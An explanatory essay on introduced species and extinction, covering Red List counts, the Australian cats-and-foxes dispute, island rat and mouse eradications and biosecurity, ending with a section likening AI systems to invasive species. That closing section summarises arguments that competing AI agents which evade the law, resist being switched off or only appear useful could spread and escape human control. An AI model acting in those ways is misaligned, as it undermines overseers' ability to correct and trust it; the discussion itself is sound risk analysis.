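Most counts start from the IUCN Red List. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, searched the 2003 edition and found introduced species listed as a cause of fewer than 2% of its 762 extinctions. A few months later, Clavero and García-Berthou (2005), in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, used the same list and got 54% for animals.

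The two teams treated missing information differently. The Red List has searchable codes for the causes of decline, but assessors had filled them in for only 39 of the 762 extinct species. None of the 129 extinct birds had a code, even though the robust white-eye's numbers, according to its written entry, collapsed after ship rats reached Lord Howe Island. Clavero and García-Berthou therefore read the entries one by one and found causes for 170 of the 680 extinct animals. Introduced species had contributed to 91 of these extinctions and were the only cause cited for 34 of them.

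Gurevitch and Padilla divided by all 762 species, which in effect treated every extinction with no known cause as one in which introduced species played no part. The reply left those extinctions out, which is more reasonable but assumes that they resembled the explained ones. That is a large assumption, because the cause was unknown for three-quarters of the animals.

Later counts used more records. Doherty, Glen and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss*, looked only at introduced mammals that eat other animals. They built a database from the Red List and about 1,000 other references, and graded how badly each predator had affected each native species. They linked 30 predator species to 738 species of birds, mammals and reptiles that were extinct or threatened with extinction. Of these, 142 were extinct (87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles), which is 58%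 of the recent extinctions in the three groups.

The other 596 species were still listed as living, although assessors thought 23 might be extinct. Some reports, including Island Conservation's *Invasive Predators Implicated in 738 Extinctions in 500 Years*, did not make this distinction. According to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*, the team linked rodents to 75 extinctions and cats to 63. These figures overlap because cats and rats live on many of the same islands and may both have preyed on the same bird species.

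Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019), in *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*, counted 935 species, including plants and invertebrates, that had died out since 1500, had possibly died out, or survived only in captivity. Introduced species had contributed to the loss of 300 of them (261 of the 782 animals and 39 of the 153 plants). Hunting and harvesting were the second most common cause for both animals and plants.

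Missing information is still a problem in this count, because the Red List gave no cause for 461 of the 935 species. The 300 cases are 32% of the whole list but 63% of the species with a known cause. If introduced species had also contributed to every unexplained loss, their share of the whole list would be 81%.

| Source | Extinctions counted | Introduced species contributed | Introduced species were the only cause listed |
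|---|---|---|---|
| Clavero and García-Berthou | 170 animals with a known cause | 54% | 20% |
| Doherty and colleagues | birds, mammals and reptiles | 58% (predatory mammals only) | no figure |
| Blackburn and colleagues | all 935 animals and plants | 32% | 13% |
| Blackburn and colleagues | the 474 with a known cause | 63% | 27% |
| Roy and colleagues (2023) | recorded animal and plant extinctions | 60% | 16% |

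The last two columns differ widely because many species faced several threats at once. A contributing cause may have accounted for most of the deaths or very few. If hunters reduce a bird species to fifty individuals and cats eat those, hunting and cats both count as contributing causes. The "only cause" column, by contrast, is too strict, because it leaves out species that would have survived the hunting if nobody had brought cats.

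All these counts also leave out local losses. Ricciardi (2004), another critic of Gurevitch and Padilla, pointed out that a species can lose many of its populations without appearing in a tally of global extinctions.

### Did the newcomers cause the losses?

Gurevitch and Padilla argued that biologists too often mistook correlation for cause, a more serious objection than their 2% figure. When people clear a forest, native plants decline and introduced plants spread, but the clearing may cause both. Removing the introduced plants would then waste time and money that could have protected the forest.

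One of their examples was the Nile perch, a large predatory fish that people introduced to Lake Victoria in the 1960s. The lake's native cichlid fish had probably been declining since the 1920s, when railways and erosion began to damage the shore, and pollution later made the water much murkier, but many biologists blamed the perch for the cichlids' disappearance. North American freshwater mussels were also in decline long before the zebra mussel arrived in the 1980s, and by 2004 it had not driven any of them extinct.

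Data on threatened species in the United States also suggested that introduced plants rarely acted alone. Introduced species threatened 602 native plants, but only 4% of these were threatened by introduced plants and not also by grazing animals or direct habitat damage. Gurevitch and Padilla accepted that the evidence was strong for some introduced species, including the brown tree snake on Guam.

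Ecologists call an introduced species a driver if it causes the native losses, and a passenger if it only benefits from the same disturbance. The best test is to remove the introduced species, because native species should recover only if it was a driver. Cory's shearwaters off Corsica raised twice as many chicks once the ship rats were gone, so the rats there were drivers. Nobody can do this test for a species that is already extinct, but the loss of birds on Guam and Big South Cape is hard to explain by disturbance because the forests were still standing.

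Blackburn and colleagues compared introduced species with native ones, which can also multiply and do damage. The Red List includes native species among the causes of only 28 of the 935 losses, always alongside another cause. For example, after hunters killed the sea otters of the North Pacific, sea urchins multiplied and ate the kelp that Steller's sea cow needed. Introduced species were the only listed cause of 126 losses. Blackburn and colleagues concluded that "passenger" described the native culprits better. But their data are the judgements of Red List assessors, so if assessors are too ready to blame introduced species, the comparison has the same bias.

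*Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* (McCreless, Huff and colleagues, 2016) tested which features of islands predicted the loss of vertebrate populations, rather than relying on opinions about causes. It covered 2,656 populations of 1,257 extinct or highly threatened species on 1,024 islands. Since 1500, 651 of those populations had disappeared. Rats, mongooses and members of the weasel family raised the risk of loss for every group of native animals, even after the model allowed for rainfall, island size and whether people lived there. Cats and pigs raised it for some groups.

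When tested on data that had been held back, the model gave a lost population a higher risk than a surviving one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guesswork. Rats did the most harm on small islands. For most groups of native animals, the risk was higher with cats and rats together than with rats alone, so cats do not usually protect birds by eating rats, although they seem to have done so on Little Barrier Island.

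This is better evidence than a list of blamed predators because it includes islands that the mammals never reached. More than half of the islands also had no human residents. But the study recorded only whether people lived on each island, which is a crude way to account for human activity because a town and a single farm would count the same. It also left out animals that are doing well, so it doesn't show how an ordinary island population fares.

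### The argument over Australia's mammals

At least 40 species of Australian mammal have died out since British colonists arrived in 1788, more than a third of the world's modern mammal extinctions. Most biologists blame cats and foxes for many of them. In *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, Wallach and Lundgren (2025) objected that this view rested on expert opinion, much as Lambert's team had objected to the count of frogs harmed by the chytrid fungus. They found no supporting study with data on both predator and prey for 76% of the mammals that officials considered threatened by foxes, and for 80% of those considered threatened by cats.

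They also found that for 44% of the populations whose loss was blamed on foxes, the last confirmed record either came from before the foxes arrived or was dated too vaguely to tell. The figure for cats was 20%.

In *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026) replied that a last record is a poor guide to the date of extinction. It shows only that the animal was alive then, and in a desert that naturalists seldom visited, it might have lived on for decades. First Nations people often remembered species surviving much later than museum records suggest, but they supplied only 9 of the 178 dates. When the critics removed faulty and undated records, every population was still present after cats arrived. On average, the last record came 41 years after cats arrived and four years after foxes did.

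The reply greatly weakens the argument from dates but adds little evidence that cats caused the losses. Cats came with the first colonists, so losses from grazing, land clearing or disease would mostly have followed their arrival too. The fox dates are more useful because foxes reached different districts in different years. In New South Wales, small kangaroo-like animals called bettongs disappeared from each district within five years of the foxes' arrival. A disease or drought would not easily produce that pattern.

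Fenced reserves and islands without cats or foxes provide further evidence. The critics' press statement, the Biodiversity Council's *Cats and foxes did it* (2026), reports that populations of threatened mammals there have grown almost sevenfold on average since 2000, while populations outside have continued to decline. Wallach and Lundgren had already argued that such places differ from the surrounding land in other ways, and that prey also increases when people fence out native predators.

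They also questioned whether Australian mammals are naive prey, citing studies in which animals were as wary of introduced predators as of native ones. This challenge is fair for a continent that has always had predators, but much less convincing for birds on an island where no mammal had hunted them.

There is strong evidence that cats and foxes now keep many Australian mammals scarce. The evidence that they caused particular extinctions a century ago is weaker, because nobody was measuring the predators or the prey. Many of the 142 extinctions counted by Doherty, who also co-wrote the reply to Wallach and Lundgren, have the same gap in evidence.

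### A few species do most of the harm

A few introduced species account for a large share of the extinctions. In The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, members of Doherty's team write that just five rodent species caused the 75 extinctions linked to rodents. Cats, a single species, contributed to about a quarter of all recent bird, mammal and reptile extinctions. According to Blackburn and colleagues, biologists blame the rosy wolfsnail for the extinction of at least 134 snail species, nearly as many extinctions as Doherty's team linked to all 30 mammals. The chytrid fungus also belongs in this group, with 90 amphibian species presumed extinct.

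Local extinctions are also linked to only a small share of introduced species. YubaNet's *Invasive alien species pose major global threats to nature*, a reprint of the press release for the IPBES review, attributes more than 1,200 local extinctions to 218 introduced species. Those 218 are about 6% of the introduced species known to do harm and 0.6% of all those that have settled somewhere new.

Predators and diseases are much more dangerous than competitors. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links introduced species to the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies. Predation played a part in 117 of these losses, damage to habitat in 31, disease in 29 and competition in only 6. (Some birds appear under more than one heading.)

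Introduced plants mostly compete with native ones, and *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* found no conclusive case of introduced plants alone exterminating a native plant. In New Zealand, where about 2,000 introduced plants grow wild, The New York Times (2008) reported only three documented extinctions of native plants. Some extinctions may be yet to happen because trees live so long.

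### The tens rule

In 1996 Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the tens rule, a rule of thumb for how many imported species become pests. Under the rule, about one imported species in ten gets into the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, or about one in every 1,000 species imported.

Williamson and Fitter used "one in ten" to mean anything from 5 to 20%. Over three steps, 1,000 imports would produce an average of 0.125 pests at 5% per step and eight at 20%.

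The last step fits the world totals well. Of the 37,000 introduced species that have settled, about 3,500, or 9.5%, are known to do harm. The share varies widely by group. IPBES's *Media Release* puts it at 6% for plants, 11% for microbes, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates. Harm is also a much lower threshold than extinction, since a weed that costs farmers money counts as a pest even if no native plant suffers.

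Vertebrates exceed the rule's one-in-ten rate at the earlier steps. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer examined the mammals, birds and freshwater fish that people had moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species settled, and about half of those spread widely. At those rates, about 250 of every 1,000 introduced vertebrate species would spread, compared with ten under the rule.

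People often chose these animals because they suited the climate, and released many of them repeatedly until some survived. Failed introductions are also less likely to be recorded, which makes the success rate look higher than it was. The gap is still too large to ignore, and it matters here because vertebrates include the rats, cats and snakes that have caused many extinctions.

### A base rate for extinction

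The simplest estimate divides the 300 extinctions in Blackburn's count by the 37,000 introduced species that have settled, which gives about eight extinctions per 1,000 species. Other reasonable choices give very different answers.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinctions with introduced species as a listed cause, per settled species | 300 / 37,000 | 8.1 |
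| Only extinctions with no other listed cause | 126 / 37,000 | 3.4 |
| Adding every extinction without a listed cause | 761 / 37,000 | 21 |
| Settled species blamed for at least one local extinction | 218 / 37,000 | 5.9 |
| Extinctions per species released, if one in ten settles | 300 / 370,000 | 0.8 |
| Lost populations of threatened vertebrates, per island with introduced mammals | at most 651 / 747 | 871 |

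The first row is the average number of extinctions per introduced species, not the probability that a given species will cause one. If one introduced snail species wiped out a hundred species and 99 other introduced animal species wiped out none, the average would be one extinction each, even though only one in a hundred caused any. The fourth row is closer to a probability, but it includes local extinctions. The probability of contributing to a global extinction must be lower, because every global extinction is also a local one.

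The fifth row shows how much the rate depends on the number of failed introductions. The ship rat that an expedition trapped on Big South Cape in 1955 was one such failure, known only because it was trapped. There must have been a great many others. But the tens rule is a poor way to estimate them for the whole world, since a species that fails in one country may settle in the next. Applying the rule once more, from releases back to imports, would give 3.7 million imported species, more than biologists have named.

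Only the last row counts landings. Ship rats count as one of the 37,000 species, although they have settled on a great many islands. If each of these species had settled in ten separate places on average, the first rate would fall from 8.1 extinctions per 1,000 species to 0.8 per 1,000 settled populations.

Separating islands from continents changes the result even more. Roy and colleagues report that 90% of the extinctions attributed mainly to introduced species happened on islands. Nobody knows what share of introductions went to islands. If a quarter did, an introduction to an island was (0.90/0.25) / (0.10/0.75) = 27 times as likely to end in an extinction as one to a continent. If half did, it was nine times as likely.

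The figure in the last row of the table is the highest because McCreless and colleagues chose islands that had held threatened or extinct animals. It is also based on the assumption that every loss happened on an island with introduced mammals, and it includes local losses. It is an upper limit for vulnerable islands and does not apply to cases such as a garden plant in France.

Many extinctions have also left no record. Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025) notes that assessors have examined only about 7.5% of known plants and animals for the Red List. They have covered nearly all birds and mammals, the groups in which introduced predators have done much of their recorded damage, so the 300 extinctions can't simply be multiplied by 13 to correct for the missing species. The larger gap is in insects and snails. The count also starts in 1500,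 so it omits any species the Pacific rat exterminated before then, and it cannot include future extinctions caused by species that arrived recently.

A single base rate is therefore not much use for deciding what to inspect at a port or for forecasting harm from AI. The chance that a plant arriving on a continent will cause an extinction is probably well below one in 1,000. The chance could be hundreds of times higher for rats arriving on a rat-free island with small endemic birds, though nobody has counted the landings that did little damage.

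### More introductions, but fewer recorded extinctions

Roy and colleagues report that people now record about 200 newly introduced species a year, more than ever before. If past trends continue, the total number of introduced species in 2050 will be about a third higher than in 2005, but Roy and colleagues expect faster growth. At eight extinctions per 1,000 settled species, each year's 200 arrivals would eventually contribute to one or two extinctions.

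That estimate assumes that new arrivals are as dangerous as earlier ones, which may be wrong. In 2017 Hanno Seebens and colleagues found that the rate of new records was still rising for most groups of organisms but had fallen for mammals since about 1950. Today's arrivals include fewer of the predators that did much of the damage on islands.

Recorded extinctions have slowed in many groups. The University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* describes work by Kristen Saban and John Wiens on 912 species that died out in the past 500 years. Introduced species on islands caused most of those extinctions, but habitat destruction is now the greater threat. In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species) that had disappeared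 in the same period, mostly mammals and birds.

Extinctions have probably slowed in part because few of the most vulnerable species remain. Rats had already reached most of the major islands and island groups, and many of the species that could not live beside them had died out. Conservation has saved others. Some of the slowdown may also be due to delays, both in the harm itself and in officially recording it, as with Hawaii's honeycreepers.

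## Removing introduced organisms and keeping them out, 1964 to 2026

Conservationists have saved some species by clearing islands of rats, which many biologists in the 1960s thought impossible. In 1959, Don Merton laid poison for brown rats on tiny Maria Island, near Auckland. By 1964, the year ship rats were overrunning Big South Cape, the Wildlife Service was sure the brown rats on Maria Island were gone.

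### Killing every rat

Eradication means removing every individual of an introduced species from a place. To eradicate rats, people must expose every one of them to poison or traps, kill them faster than they breed, and stop others from arriving. If they kill nearly all the rats, the survivors can rebuild the population. A population that doubles every two months, with a growth rate r of 0.35 a month, can recover from a 99% kill in ln(100)/0.35, or about 13 months. Trappers would have to remove about 30% of such a population each month just to stop it growing, and rats become harder to find as they become scarce.

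Eradication is also less likely to succeed when there are more rats. If each of N rats has a chance q of surviving the poison, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is (1 − q)^N. With 10,000 rats and a q of one in 10,000, that chance is 37%. To raise it to 90%, q must fall to about one in 100,000. In practice, the rats' chances of survival aren't independent, because a helicopter may miss a strip where several rats live.

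Early poisons acted quickly, so a rat that ate a little felt ill and avoided the bait afterwards. The anticoagulants of the late 1970s, which stop blood from clotting, solved this problem by acting slowly. Most eradications use brodifacoum, and a rat can eat a lethal dose of it several days before feeling any effect. Russell and Broome (2016), in *Fifty years of rodent eradications in New Zealand*, call these poisons the breakthrough that made it possible to clear larger islands. Helicopters allowed crews to bait rough country, and from the mid-1990s satellite navigation recorded their flight paths, so pilots could go back and fill the gaps. Crews prefer to bait in winter, when animals are hungry and few are breeding. They traditionally waited two years without a sign of rats before declaring success.

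### From islets to South Georgia

In 2001, New Zealand cleared brown rats from Campbell Island, which covers 11,300 hectares. Larger and more difficult islands followed. The costs in the table are rounded totals, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Island | Target | Hectares baited | Date of baiting | Cost | Result | Cost per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie | rabbits, ship rats, mice | 12,800 | 2010–11 | A$25 million | cleared | A$2,000 |
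| South Georgia | brown rats, mice | 108,700 | 2011–15 | £10 million | cleared | £90 |
| Lord Howe | ship rats, mice | 1,455 | 2019 | A$16 million | rats found again in 2021, then removed | A$11,000 |
| Gough | mice | 6,500 | 2021 | over £9 million | failed | £1,400 |
| Marion | mice | 30,000 | planned for 2029 | US$25 million | | US$830 |

Ice covers most of South Georgia, so the area baited was much smaller than the island. Glaciers that rats could not cross also divided the coast into sections, so the South Georgia Heritage Trust, a charity, could clear one section at a time. Clearing Lord Howe cost far more per hectare, partly because several hundred people live there. Staff had to place bait in and around buildings and protect children, pets and livestock from the poison.

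Native animals have recovered on all three cleared islands. The Mouse-Free Marion Project's *Quarterly Newsletter Issue 18 July 2026* (2026) reports that the success rate of black-winged petrel nests on Lord Howe rose from as little as 2.5% to 67% within a year. The Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless rail, increased from fewer than 500 to more than 2,200.

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,550 recorded attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. It gives a success rate of 88%, excluding islands that the animals later reinvaded. For rats, 545 attempts succeeded, 74 failed and 135 ended in reinvasion. Counting reinvasions as failures lowers the rate for rats from 88% to 72%. The true rate could be lower still, because people tend to underreport failures.

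The poison can also kill native animals, and traces of it can persist. *Anticoagulant residues associated with an attempted rodent eradication* found brodifacoum in some geckos, fish and birds on Midway Atoll, north-west of Hawaii, throughout a year of sampling, but none in drinking water.

Removing rats can help unwanted species as well as native ones. Wolf, Young and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive rat eradication strongly impacts plant recruitment on a tropical atoll*, counted seedlings on Palmyra, the atoll where the sihek now lives. Before people used bait to remove the ship rats in 2011, 55 survey strips contained no seedlings of *Pisonia grandis*, a native tree in which seabirds nest. A month after the baiting, the strips averaged 12.5 seedlings each. But rats had also been eating coconuts, and within five years seedlings of the introduced coconut palm had increased 13-fold. The palms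 compete with *Pisonia* for water, so people may have to control them too.

### The mice of Gough and Marion

Mice are harder to eradicate than rats. Spatz and colleagues report a 73% success rate for mouse eradications, and two large projects have failed since the period their records cover.

In 2021 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British charity, led an attempt to eradicate mice from Gough Island in the South Atlantic, where they eat the chicks of threatened seabirds. Staff first took 84 moorhens and 100 buntings, of species native only to Gough, into captivity to protect them from the poison, according to *Lessons Learned for Pre-Emptive Capture Management as a Tool for Wildlife Conservation*. Helicopters then spread bait between June and August. A few months later a camera filmed a live mouse, and the project's leader told BBC News, in *Heartbreak over 'failed'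 bid to remove Gough Island's mice*, that there were probably more. Further sightings confirmed that there were. The seabirds bred very successfully while there were few mice, according to the RSPB's *Phenomenal seabird breeding success on Gough Island*.

One problem was that slugs ate the bait. A presentation from Landcare Research (2022), a New Zealand institute, describes lowland areas where the bait had vanished although no mice were left to eat it. The Midway attempt also failed, in 2023, and 24 people then met in New Zealand to work out why. *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands* (Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group considered three explanations: other animals had left too little bait for the mice, some mice had refused it, or the poison was too weak. The group found support for the first two, but no single cause.

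On both islands mice had learned to eat seabirds, so some may have preferred meat to bait made from grain. Mice also nibble at many foods instead of finishing one, and need more brodifacoum for their weight than rats do. The two failures may also have been bad luck, since if 27% of attempts fail, two given attempts will both fail about 7% of the time. But nearly all attempts from 2007 until Gough had succeeded, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. Springer and colleagues add that many projects planned for success and collected little information during the baiting that could explain a failure.

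A 2011 attempt to eradicate Pacific rats from Henderson Island in the South Pacific nearly succeeded, but the population recovered. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* used the loss of genetic variety to estimate that about 60 to 80 rats had survived.

The next big attempt to eradicate mice is planned for Marion Island, a South African territory in the Southern Ocean. The island is more than four times the size of Gough, and its mice also attack seabirds. *An update on the Mouse-Free Marion (MFM) Project* (Wolfaardt and Makhado, 2026) gives 2029 as the target date, if the project has the money and permits by then. In a small trial in May 2025, mice ate the bait readily, but their numbers did not fall to zero, probably because others moved in from untreated land. A larger trial, over 975 hectares, should follow in April and May 2027. The project is also testing smaller pellets, which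 put more pieces of bait on the ground for the same weight. One new type has 714 pellets per kilogram, compared with 500 for the standard type.

### The first rat ashore

Rats can return to islands that have been cleared of them. Staff at Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off western Canada, removed ship rats from two islands in 2013, and brown rats later invaded both. On the nearby Bischof Islands, brown rats reappeared after eradication attempts in 2003 and 2011. Sjodin, Irvine and colleagues (2020), in *Rattus population genomics across the Haida Gwaii archipelago provides a framework*, compared the DNA of the new rats with that of rats present before the removals and rats from neighbouring islands. The new rats had all come from Lyell Island rather than descending from survivors of the poisoning, so better baiting would not have helped. The researchers proposed clearing groups of connected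 islands together.

The alternative is to catch each new rat as it lands. In 2005 James Russell and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had tried this with a single brown rat. They fitted a male with a radio collar, released it on Motuhoropapa, a rat-free island of about ten hectares near Auckland, and followed it for four weeks before trying to catch it. According to the *Supplementary Methods*, they set five traps in a three-metre circle around its den, baited them with salmon and salami, and handled them through plastic so that they would not smell of people. They also used trained dogs.

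None of this worked, and after about ten weeks the rat swam the 400 metres to the next island, where it avoided more traps, poison and dogs. It died in a trap baited with fresh penguin meat, 18 weeks after its release. Live Science's *World's Most Elusive Rat Dead After 18-Week Chase* gives the researchers' explanation that a lone rat behaves differently from one in a crowd and has less reason to take bait when it has no competitors for food.

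This was only one rat, perhaps an unusually wary one. But the researchers knew it was there and where it slept, which nobody would know about a real stowaway. A pregnant female would also have had time to raise a litter, and her young might have started breeding before anyone caught her. Researchers later released five more males, one at a time, on a rat-free island. They stayed near the release site for about three days and then ranged widely, so traps near a landing place are most likely to catch a rat in the first few days.

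New Zealand's government aims to remove rats, possums and members of the weasel family from the whole country by 2050, under a programme called Predator Free 2050 that began in 2016. In 2025 the government closed the company that had funded much of the work, handed the task to its conservation department and added feral cats to the animals to be removed. Russell and Broome report that by 2016 people had cleared about a third of New Zealand's islands larger than five hectares, but these made up only 10% of its offshore island area.

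New Zealand's two main islands are much harder to clear, because land next to a cleared area usually still has pests. Inside Government's *Final push for Predator Free Mahia* (2026) describes a NZ$4.86 million project to remove possums from 14,500 hectares of a peninsula. The nine-year project should finish in 2027. At the same cost per hectare, removing possums but not rats from the whole country would cost about NZ$9 billion.

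### Remedies that did more harm

Marion Island has had an eradication before. In 1949 people brought five cats to control the mice, which had arrived with sealers or whalers. The cats also ate seabirds. By the 1970s more than 2,000 cats were killing an estimated 450,000 birds a year, according to Correio Braziliense's *Cinco gatos levados a uma ilha para combater ratos causaram desastre ambiental* (2026).

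In 1977 officials released a cat virus on Marion Island, which killed most of the cats. It could not kill them all, as we would expect from the threshold model for a disease with only one host. Hunters and trappers then spent 14,725 hours removing the rest and caught the last one in 1991 (*In 1949, five cats were put ashore on sub-Antarctic Marion Island*, 2026).

Correio Braziliense blames the removal of the cats for the later increase in mice. This would be an example of mesopredator release, in which smaller predators multiply after a larger one is removed, but the timing is only weak evidence for it. People first saw Marion's mice attack seabirds in 2003, twelve years after the last cat died. By then the climate had also warmed, which lets mice breed for more of the year, and the mice had eaten most of the island's insects.

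On Rathlin, an inhabited island off Northern Ireland, people released ferrets in the 1980s to control rabbits. They claimed the ferrets were all male, but some were female. In 2017 one ferret killed 26 puffins in two days. RSE Magazine's *Les furets avaient envahi cette île* reports that a five-year project removed 98 ferrets, and in March 2026 the RSPB declared the island free of them. Manx shearwaters have since nested there for the first time in twenty years.

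Cats and ferrets, like the mongooses and wolfsnails released elsewhere, could live on many kinds of prey, so they could survive when the pest was scarce. Pest controllers reduce this risk by choosing an insect or disease that can live only on the pest, and testing it on native species first. They can also release something that cannot establish itself, such as the male mosquitoes released in Hawaii.

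### Treating frogs for Bd

Nobody has a method for removing Bd from a whole region. Rats come to bait because they have to look for food, but Bd can remain in water, in tadpoles and on tolerant frogs. Antifungal drugs can cure a frog in captivity, but the frog can catch the fungus again as soon as it returns to its stream.

In 2015, Jaime Bosch and colleagues reported the first local success in removing chytrid fungus, after five years of work on the Mallorcan midwife toad. They took tadpoles out of infected pools, treated them with an antifungal drug and put them back, but the infection returned. They then treated the tadpoles again and disinfected the pools and surrounding rocks. The fungus disappeared from four of five pools and was still absent two years later. Mallorca was an unusually easy place to try this, because the toad was the only amphibian at these small rocky pools. In a rainforest,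 disinfectant would kill much of the other life in the streams, and infected frogs could come back from the forest.

The fungus had probably reached those toads through a captive breeding programme meant to save them. In 2008 Susan Walker and colleagues traced the infection to the programme, where the toads had shared a facility with clawed frogs from South Africa. Zoos now take much more care to keep species apart. Captive colonies have prevented several extinctions, including that of the Panamanian golden frog, which nobody has recorded in the wild since 2009. But a colony can't remove the fungus from the wild, so its frogs may need care for decades.

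Other researchers are trying to help frogs live with the fungus. In 2024 Anthony Waddle and colleagues tested shelters made of black-painted bricks inside small greenhouses with green and golden bell frogs, an Australian species. The frogs chose the warm holes in the bricks, and the heat helped them clear their infections. Frogs that recovered this way were also more likely to survive a second infection, even in cool conditions. The experiment took place in enclosures, so it does not show that shelters can restore a wild population. The shelters are also unlikely to suit species that need cool mountain streams.

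Selective breeding is at an earlier stage. In 2019 Tiffany Kosch and colleagues infected captive southern corroboree frogs, a small Australian species, with chytrid and found genetic differences associated with survival. Breeders could use these differences to choose parents, but progress will be slow if many genes each have a small effect. The strongest results in the wild so far come from Knapp's team in California, which moved frogs that had already become more resistant on their own.

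### Keeping organisms out

Biosecurity is the use of inspection, quarantine and surveillance to stop organisms from arriving or settling. On South Georgia, teams with dogs searched vessels 82 times between June 2025 and May 2026. The island government's *Annual Biosecurity Review 25/26 and release of new Standard Operating Procedures* reports that the dogs sometimes smelled traces of rodents but nobody found a live one. Staff also inspected 1,361 items of cargo and found mostly plant matter and small invertebrates. Finding no live rodents could mean that few rats board the vessels, or that the searches miss them. For this reason the government also puts out sticks and non-toxic bait on shore, which would show toothmarks if a rat gnawed them.

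An international convention on ballast water, in force since 2017, applies to ships worldwide. It first required them to exchange their ballast in the open ocean, where coastal organisms are less likely to survive, and later to treat it. Each cubic metre of treated water must contain fewer than ten living organisms that measure 0.05 millimetres or more, so a ship that pumps out 10,000 cubic metres may legally release nearly 100,000. The limit lowers the chance that enough organisms arrive together to found a population, but does not remove it.

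In 2016 the United States banned imports of 201 species of salamander to keep out the salamander fungus. The European Union began requiring quarantine and testing for traded salamanders in 2018. The American ban does not cover frogs and toads, although researchers have found the fungus on fire-bellied toads in the pet trade. The ban may have worked, since the 11,000 tests on wild American amphibians did not find the fungus, but it might not have arrived by the time of those tests even without the ban.

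Prevention is usually cheaper than eradication. On Rathlin it would have cost nothing, because people released the ferrets on purpose. The project to remove them had a budget of £4.5 million, which also covered work on rats. The comparison is less clear for accidental arrivals. If inspections on South Georgia cost £200,000 a year, the £10 million spent on eradication there would pay for fifty years of inspections. They would be worth the money if they prevented one invasion in that time, but a government with hundreds of islands cannot inspect every boat.

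Even so, governments spend far more after an invasion than before one. In 2022 Ross Cuthbert and colleagues found records of about $73 billion spent since 1960 on managing introduced species after they arrived, and less than $3 billion on keeping them out.

### What people can undo

On Lord Howe, removing the rats could help only species that still had living members. The woodhen had survived on the island and multiplied there. The giant stick insect had disappeared from the main island, but people bred more from the few on the sea stack, so it can return. The robust white-eye and the Lord Howe gerygone had been extinct for about ninety years when helicopters spread the bait.

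People sometimes release a close relative in place of an extinct species. In 2005 biologists moved snipe from the Snares Islands, south of New Zealand, to an island near Big South Cape, where they do much of what the Stewart Island snipe once did. Others hope to rebuild extinct animals from their DNA. In 2022 Jianqing Lin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the genome of Maclear's rat, the extinct Christmas Island species, using the brown rat's genome as a guide. Nearly 5% of the Maclear's rat genome was unrecoverable, including many genes for smell and immunity.

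## AI systems compared with invasive species, 2023 to 2026

In one version of the comparison between AI and introduced organisms, the AI system itself spreads. Hendrycks (2023) gives an early and influential argument for taking this seriously in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He expects companies, armies and private users to run many competing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), rather than a single program to escape from a laboratory and take control overnight. He argues that the agents that spread most widely will tend to be those whose behaviour helps them spread while harming people.

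### The argument from natural selection

Natural selection needs only three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, each generation must resemble the one before, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three. Companies adapt them for different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers take up some products and drop others. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many websites, and Microsoft turned to a new browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

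Even a small advantage, if it lasts, can make a variant the most common. If a variant starts as 1% of the agents in use and spreads 10% faster per generation than the rest, it becomes the majority after 49 generations. A generation might be a yearly product release, but Hendrycks thinks that AI systems able to design or copy their successors could go through several generations in a few minutes.

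Hendrycks then considers which variants would spread. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another only tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options and will generally do better where breaking the law is an advantage. Agents that are hard to switch off will outlast those that are easy to switch off, and an agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. He calls such traits selfish, but doesn't mean that the software has bad intentions. The lancet fluke, a parasite of cattle, likewise has no malice when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass where a grazing animal will eat it.

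But the three conditions show only that whatever spreads fastest will become common. Dairy cows meet them too, and farmers have bred cows that are easy to handle. Hendrycks therefore needs a further claim, that competition will lead people to accept dangerous traits or stop checking for them. He points out that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read, whereas newer systems learn for themselves in ways their developers don't fully understand. This is good evidence that people will give up some understanding for better performance, but not that the systems have become selfish. Hendrycks describes his account of how they might become so as hypothetical.

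### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They wrote about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that pass on variation when copied and so undergo selection. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, the systems multiply in an open environment, and whatever helps them multiply becomes more common whether or not anyone wants it.

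Very simple programs have already evolved in this way inside closed experiments. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human direction. Experiments like this have produced parasitic programs, and parasites of those parasites.

Müller's team thinks some current research is gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version does anything useful. Some of the changes improve the system's ability to write code, which may lead to further improvements.

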